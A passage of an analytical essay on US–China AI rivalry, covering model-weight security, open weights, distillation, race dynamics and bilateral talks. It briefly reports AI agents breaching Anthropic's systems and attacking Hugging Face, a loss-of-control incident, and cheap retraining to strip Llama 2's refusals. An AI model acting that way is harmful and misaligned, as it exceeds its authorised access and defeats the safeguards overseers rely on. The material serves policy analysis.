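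The third case was an attack by researchers. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by the start-up Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug-bounty rules, which Cathedral disputed. If agents can do this kind of work cheaply, amateurs may soon be able to carry out attacks that once required a professional team, and each of RAND's levels will stop fewer people than it did in 2024.

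American companies don't always disclose break-ins. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion more than a year later.

The best-known Chinese case dates from January 2025, when the cloud-security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of records, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz got in touch. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with a model's training, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). In September 2025 someone leaked over 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes censorship systems. Geedge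 isn't a frontier developer, but the leak suggests that working closely with the state doesn't guarantee good security. No newer theft from a Chinese frontier developer seems to be public.

The longer American list may reflect more disclosure rather than worse security. American prosecutors file charges in open court, while Chinese companies report incidents mainly to officials. For example, if American developers suffered ten serious thefts and half became public, while Chinese developers suffered 20 and a tenth became public, people would know of five American thefts and only two Chinese ones. American developers are probably also more attractive targets, since they have the most capable models and keep the weights private.

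Both lists probably leave out the worst cases. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. The lack of any known state theft of frontier weights is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Open weights as a security choice

If a developer chooses to publish a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. The EU's Code of Practice reflects this. Its security duties end once the developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model that is less capable than one people can already download.

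A developer can't take back a model once it has been published or leaked. In March 2023, Meta's first Llama model leaked online about a week after the company began giving approved researchers access. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Even a government that can shut down a company overnight can't retrieve copies from computers abroad.

Removing a published model's safeguards is also cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a version of Llama 2 to stop refusing harmful requests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks, should be harder to undo, because a user has to teach the model the missing skill.

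Chinese developers now release many of the most popular open models. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and had open weights. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can switch between models, so its ranking doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Mistral also publishes weights, as do Google and OpenAI for models weaker than their best. Releasing weights is irreversible, so OpenAI was sensible to test its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. It retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

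One safety argument for open weights is that outsiders can examine a downloaded model in ways that its developer might not allow. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, says that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. She and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face also argue that much of the danger comes from what surrounds a model, such as software that lets it run code or open files. Controlling that software doesn't require keeping the weights secret.

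Open models are also usually cheaper, and people around the world can adapt them without a foreign company's permission. Open models make it harder for a few companies, or the governments that regulate those companies, to decide who may use advanced AI. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere.

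Stoica's argument is strongest when open models are nearly as good as closed ones. If open models are nine months behind, keeping the best weights secret gives hospitals and software companies nine months to fix the flaws a new model can find. Outside inspection is also valuable. An inspector who discovers a dangerous ability after publication can warn people and improve the next version, but cannot recall the published one.

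Anthropic observes that some Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg, and ByteDance has long kept its main Doubao models closed. Chinese officials can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but they can't recall weights that are already abroad. But keeping the weights closed prevents foreigners from examining them and gives thieves a reason to steal them.

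### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The method is common and often legitimate, for instance when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. American developers object when rivals secretly distill their models in violation of the terms of use.

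In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of under 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the per-account query limit in RAND's third security level would probably not have stopped them. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1 percent, to DeepSeek. Those exchanges are unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

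OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, and Anthropic calls it "systematic industrial espionage". All three sell models that compete with the alleged copies. The White House has published a memo on the practice, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

Chinese developers and officials reject much of this. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, its researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained it on OpenAI's answers, although its training data came from the web and could have included some. American developers who complain are also open to the reply that they too trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. But not everyone in China denies the copying. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation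 the "back door" the country's AI developers depend on.

Distillation matters for safety because the copier can train on the useful answers and leave out the refusals, which spreads the original model's abilities without its safeguards. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but if the copier publishes its weights, no one can take those abilities back.

Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law is uncertain. Even a clear ban would be hard to enforce abroad. Developers will probably achieve more by closing suspicious accounts and sharing information about them than by going to court.

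## How a race between countries changes the answer

American developers want to stop distillation partly because it shrinks their lead over China. Anthropic treats that lead as a safety measure in itself. But racing to stay ahead also pushes a country's developers to cut safety work. This pressure, known as race dynamics, could cancel any safety gained from the country's courts and newspapers.

### What a lead could buy

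Anthropic argues that a large lead gives developers time to be cautious. If Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, it expects companies in both countries to release products faster and skip safety checks, and governments to put off safety rules for fear of falling behind. A developer with an 18-month lead could spend six months fixing a dangerous model and still be a year ahead. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage.

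In September 2026 Amodei proposed using some of the lead to slow down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI misbehaves. Now he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

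His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had started work. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

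In a passage that Bauschard discusses, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. Suppose Chinese models are nine months behind. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would be gone after 18 months, and the Americans would have gained nine months for safety work. That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, so he needs a longer lead or Chinese cooperation. He asks for tighter export controls on chips to extend the lead, and for talks with Beijing to seek cooperation.

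The calculation may be too pessimistic. If Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, as Anthropic says, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy, and they would slow down too.

The bigger weakness is that a lead improves safety only if somebody uses it for that purpose. No American law requires a developer that is far ahead to slow down, and a government that values its lead may prefer to extend it. The day after Amodei's essay, President Trump said he wanted to keep the United States ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

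### The fear of losing

Trump's sentence contains the main objection to the whole strategy. If the winner takes everything, any precaution that slows a country down looks like a step towards defeat, whether that country is ahead or behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of American policy to this zero-sum story, in which the first country to reach something like AGI wins because it can use the technology to gain a strategic advantage.

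Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might make Chinese leaders think they are running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on what those leaders might do if they thought American companies were nearing AGI. They could move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort before its advantage became permanent. This is speculation, but China would have a real incentive to do these things if both governments believed that second place means subjugation.

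Bauschard also asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has better drones, more factories using AI or stronger cyber defences, and a company that is ahead in September may be behind in October. If no single lead decides everything, the case for racing weakens. Unlike some critics, though, he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

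Americans have raced against an imaginary lead before. In the late 1950s, politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, American intelligence had learned from satellite photographs that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, fewer than the United States. The American government still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. For several years, elections and a free press helped to spread the mistaken belief rather than correct it.

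### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe the problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*. The team with the highest score wins.
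4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise, with probability *1 − s*, it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others.

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works. At 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

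Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s(1 − e)*, so the difference is *es*, and the cut brings an expected gain of *esε/μ*. The cut also has a cost. With *n* equally careful teams, each would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of *ε*. The expected cost is therefore *ε/n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

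*s = μ / (e × n)*, or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With two teams and *μ* equal to 1, both teams choose complete safety when enmity is 0.5. They choose a safety level of two-thirds when enmity is 0.75 and one-half when it is 1, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to one-third and then to one-half. The teams take more risk only because they mind losing more; their competence and fear of disaster are unchanged.

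Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
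| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous throughout the table, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high *μ*) and teams know only their own strength. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a team that sees a rival close behind knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. Depending on the model's other parameters, disaster may be more likely when teams know only their own capability or when they know everyone's. With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* equal to 2, the chance of disaster is 33 percent if teams know only their own capability and 42 percent if they know both teams'.

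The case in which everyone knows everything is closest to the argument about America's lead. Call the capability gap between the top two teams *Δ*. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's, so winning is worth at most *s − Δ* to it. Losing is worth *s(1 − e)*. It gives up the chase if the leader's safety level is no higher than:

*s = Δ / e*

The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the countries. This formula supports Anthropic, because a bigger lead allows more caution, but it also supports Anthropic's critics, because extending the lead can increase enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. If it doubles its lead to 0.6 in a way that also doubles the enmity to 1, its safety level is still 0.6. Chip controls might therefore not improve safety if they increase enmity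 with China in the same proportion as they increase the lead over it.

The model can also show what happens when a law binds only the leader, although Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. An unregulated leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader's home country requires 0.8, the rival can win with a safety level slightly under 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to about 50 percent even though the regulated team loses. A weaker law that requires 0.5 is worse than no law, because the rival can then win with slightly under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, even the strict law increases the risk, because an unregulated leader would have won with a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40 percent chance of disaster. In this model, the common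 warning that one-sided regulation helps only the reckless is therefore true only for some combinations of enmity and legal strictness.

The model assumes the race has a single finish line, while Anthropic expects a continuing contest that neither side conclusively wins. It also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, though customers will pay for reliable AI. The only bad outcome it includes is an accident, so it leaves out what a government might do with an AI that works as intended.

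### When racing stops paying

Racing to keep a democratic developer in the lead defeats its own purpose if the race adds more danger than the lead removes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if a democratic developer leads and 10 percent otherwise, and that racing would raise the chance of a democratic lead from 70 to 90 percent. The better odds of a democratic lead would cut the overall chance of catastrophe from 6.5 to 5.5 percent, so racing would increase the danger if it added more than 1 percentage point of risk.

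*Without racing: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%*

*With racing: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%*

If racing changes nothing else, it lowers the risk by one percentage point, from 6.5 to 5.5 percent. But haste could make AI more dangerous whichever country leads. Racing would cancel that gain if it multiplied both risks by about 1.18 (6.5 divided by 5.5), raising the 5 percent risk to 5.9 percent and the 10 percent risk to 11.8 percent. Any larger increase would make racing more dangerous overall.

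All these inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Risk if a democratic developer leads | Risk otherwise | Chance of a democratic lead, without and with racing | Racing backfires if it multiplies risk by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 70%, 90% | 1.18 |
| 2% | 10% | 70%, 90% | 1.57 |
| 8% | 10% | 70%, 90% | 1.05 |
| 5% | 10% | 90%, 95% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 55% | 70%, 90% | 1.02 |

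People whose greatest fear is Chinese repression would widen the gap between the first two columns, especially if they count permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe. People who think American developers already have a secure lead would prefer the fourth row, where there is little left to gain from racing. Nobody has measured the multiplier, though the shrinking test times that the Financial Times reported at OpenAI suggest that it is above 1.

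The last row is roughly the position of Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he attacked the "entente" strategy, which Amodei had endorsed that autumn. Under it, a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI, uses it to achieve military superiority, and offers other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperate. Tegmark replied that nobody is close to knowing how to control AI much smarter than people, so the winner would lose control too. He called the competition a suicide race rather than an arms race. He wants the United States and China, out of self-interest, to each ban their own companies from building uncontrollable AI while they continue to compete with AI tools that people can control.

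If Tegmark is right about control, the builder's nationality hardly matters, and even a 2 percent increase in risk cancels the benefit of racing. Amodei, by contrast, thinks that people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also expects Chinese projects to take "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". That description of US companies is hard to reconcile with the worst known loss of control, which happened in San Francisco in the summer of 2026.

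Tegmark's alternative would require each government to believe in the danger and trust that the other wasn't secretly building the forbidden system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a full treaty text and acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It still recommends the treaty, on the ground that racing is even more dangerous.

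Other critics doubt that American developers are accountable enough to justify a large gap between the two risks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that he wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors and backs that requirement with heavy fines. He also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

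Karpf's criticism is fair when applied to an arrangement that Anthropic could end at any time, but less fair to Amodei's November essay, in which he asks Congress to make evaluators compulsory and leave developers' liability for harm intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on liability and on letting states go further than a federal law. If Congress adopted these proposals, they might justify the 5 percent in the first row of the table. At present, the 8 percent in the third row may be more accurate.

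### Competitors under the same law

American developers' closest competitors are mostly other American developers, so a two-year lead over China would not relieve the pressure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put on each other.

Anthropic's promises illustrate this pressure. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. Time also reported that the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic considers itself the leader and sees a significant risk of catastrophe, which applies the argument for a lead to a single company. Karpf thinks Anthropic is now winning the race. If so, a delay would depend mainly on how the company judges the danger.

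On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first. The organisers also cite the dropped commitments. By their count, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Next Web reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Anthropic also had the highest grade on the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which suggests that the other companies graded are no safer.

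Amodei's defence is what he calls a "race to the top", in which job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in front and that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He doubts that the better practices justify the race to superintelligence, since he considers even the best practices badly inadequate.

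If no company will stop alone, companies could agree to slow down together, but American competition law discourages that. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public support for a slowdown, the Associated Press reports. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses. The suit may well fail, because courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than several executives publicly praising the same idea. It still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a joint delay.

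Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition to an exemption is reasonable, since companies that may lawfully agree to delay products could also use the delay to keep prices high. A statute that made every developer slow down would avoid the problem, because developers would be obeying a law rather than colluding. Here the home country's courts, supposedly the source of a democracy's advantage, make caution harder for developers that want it.

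### Two governments that won't slow down

Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed Amodei's proposal. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI and said they were raising things that "won't happen" (Superville and Tang). The next day he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026). Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks major safety legislation is improbable before a serious incident. Later that month Trump signed the White House Accord with the developers, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

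*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The state-run Global Times gathered three researchers to criticise it. One of them, Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation on pacing AI development while he tries to cut off its chips and widen the American lead. Another, Liu Shaoshan, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

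Xiang's complaint is a good one, although Chinese state media have an obvious interest in opposing chip controls. Amodei's plan asks China to slow down together with a rival that intends to stay ahead. The American journalist Alex Shultz makes a similar point in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), where he accuses Amodei of agitating for the AI Cold War that Amodei claims not to want. The reply is that Washington would never accept a slowdown that China could exploit, so a plan without chip controls would be fairer to Beijing but would probably never happen.

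### The talks since September

Even so, the two governments began to negotiate within two weeks. When Xi visited Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI".

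The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not announced who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These gaps matter because a government can't report an incident that its developers haven't reported to it. China's four-hour rule might help Beijing if the incident met the rule's thresholds. Washington would depend mostly on what American companies chose to disclose.

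On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could achieve more than the hotline, because if both countries' developers ran the same tests for loss of control, each government would have a better idea of how careful the other's companies were.

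Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than President Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Neither agreement includes a public method of checking compliance or covers a company that loses control of its own model.

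Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the talks, since he thinks the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Combining chip controls with talks is close to what Amodei proposed, and China kept talking despite the restrictions. This is some evidence that chip controls don't increase hostility enough to prevent cooperation, at least on subjects where neither side has to give up much.

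The events in Shenzhen are weaker evidence for Anthropic's view that a large US lead makes China more willing to cooperate, because the reluctance there was mostly American. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A country that is behind prefers rules that restrain the country ahead, so Xi's appeal may reflect China's position in the race as much as concern about safety. For the same reason, the country ahead has less to gain from a deal as its lead grows.

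The US and Chinese governments have so far not agreed to any limit on how fast AI is developed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid jumps in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying that both sides follow them.

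Verification would give each country more information about the other's progress, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model often makes a race more dangerous. But they also note that secrecy hinders trust, and that trust lowers enmity and makes agreements possible. Inspectors who could confirm that a developer had slowed down, without revealing how good its best model was, would avoid most of this tradeoff.
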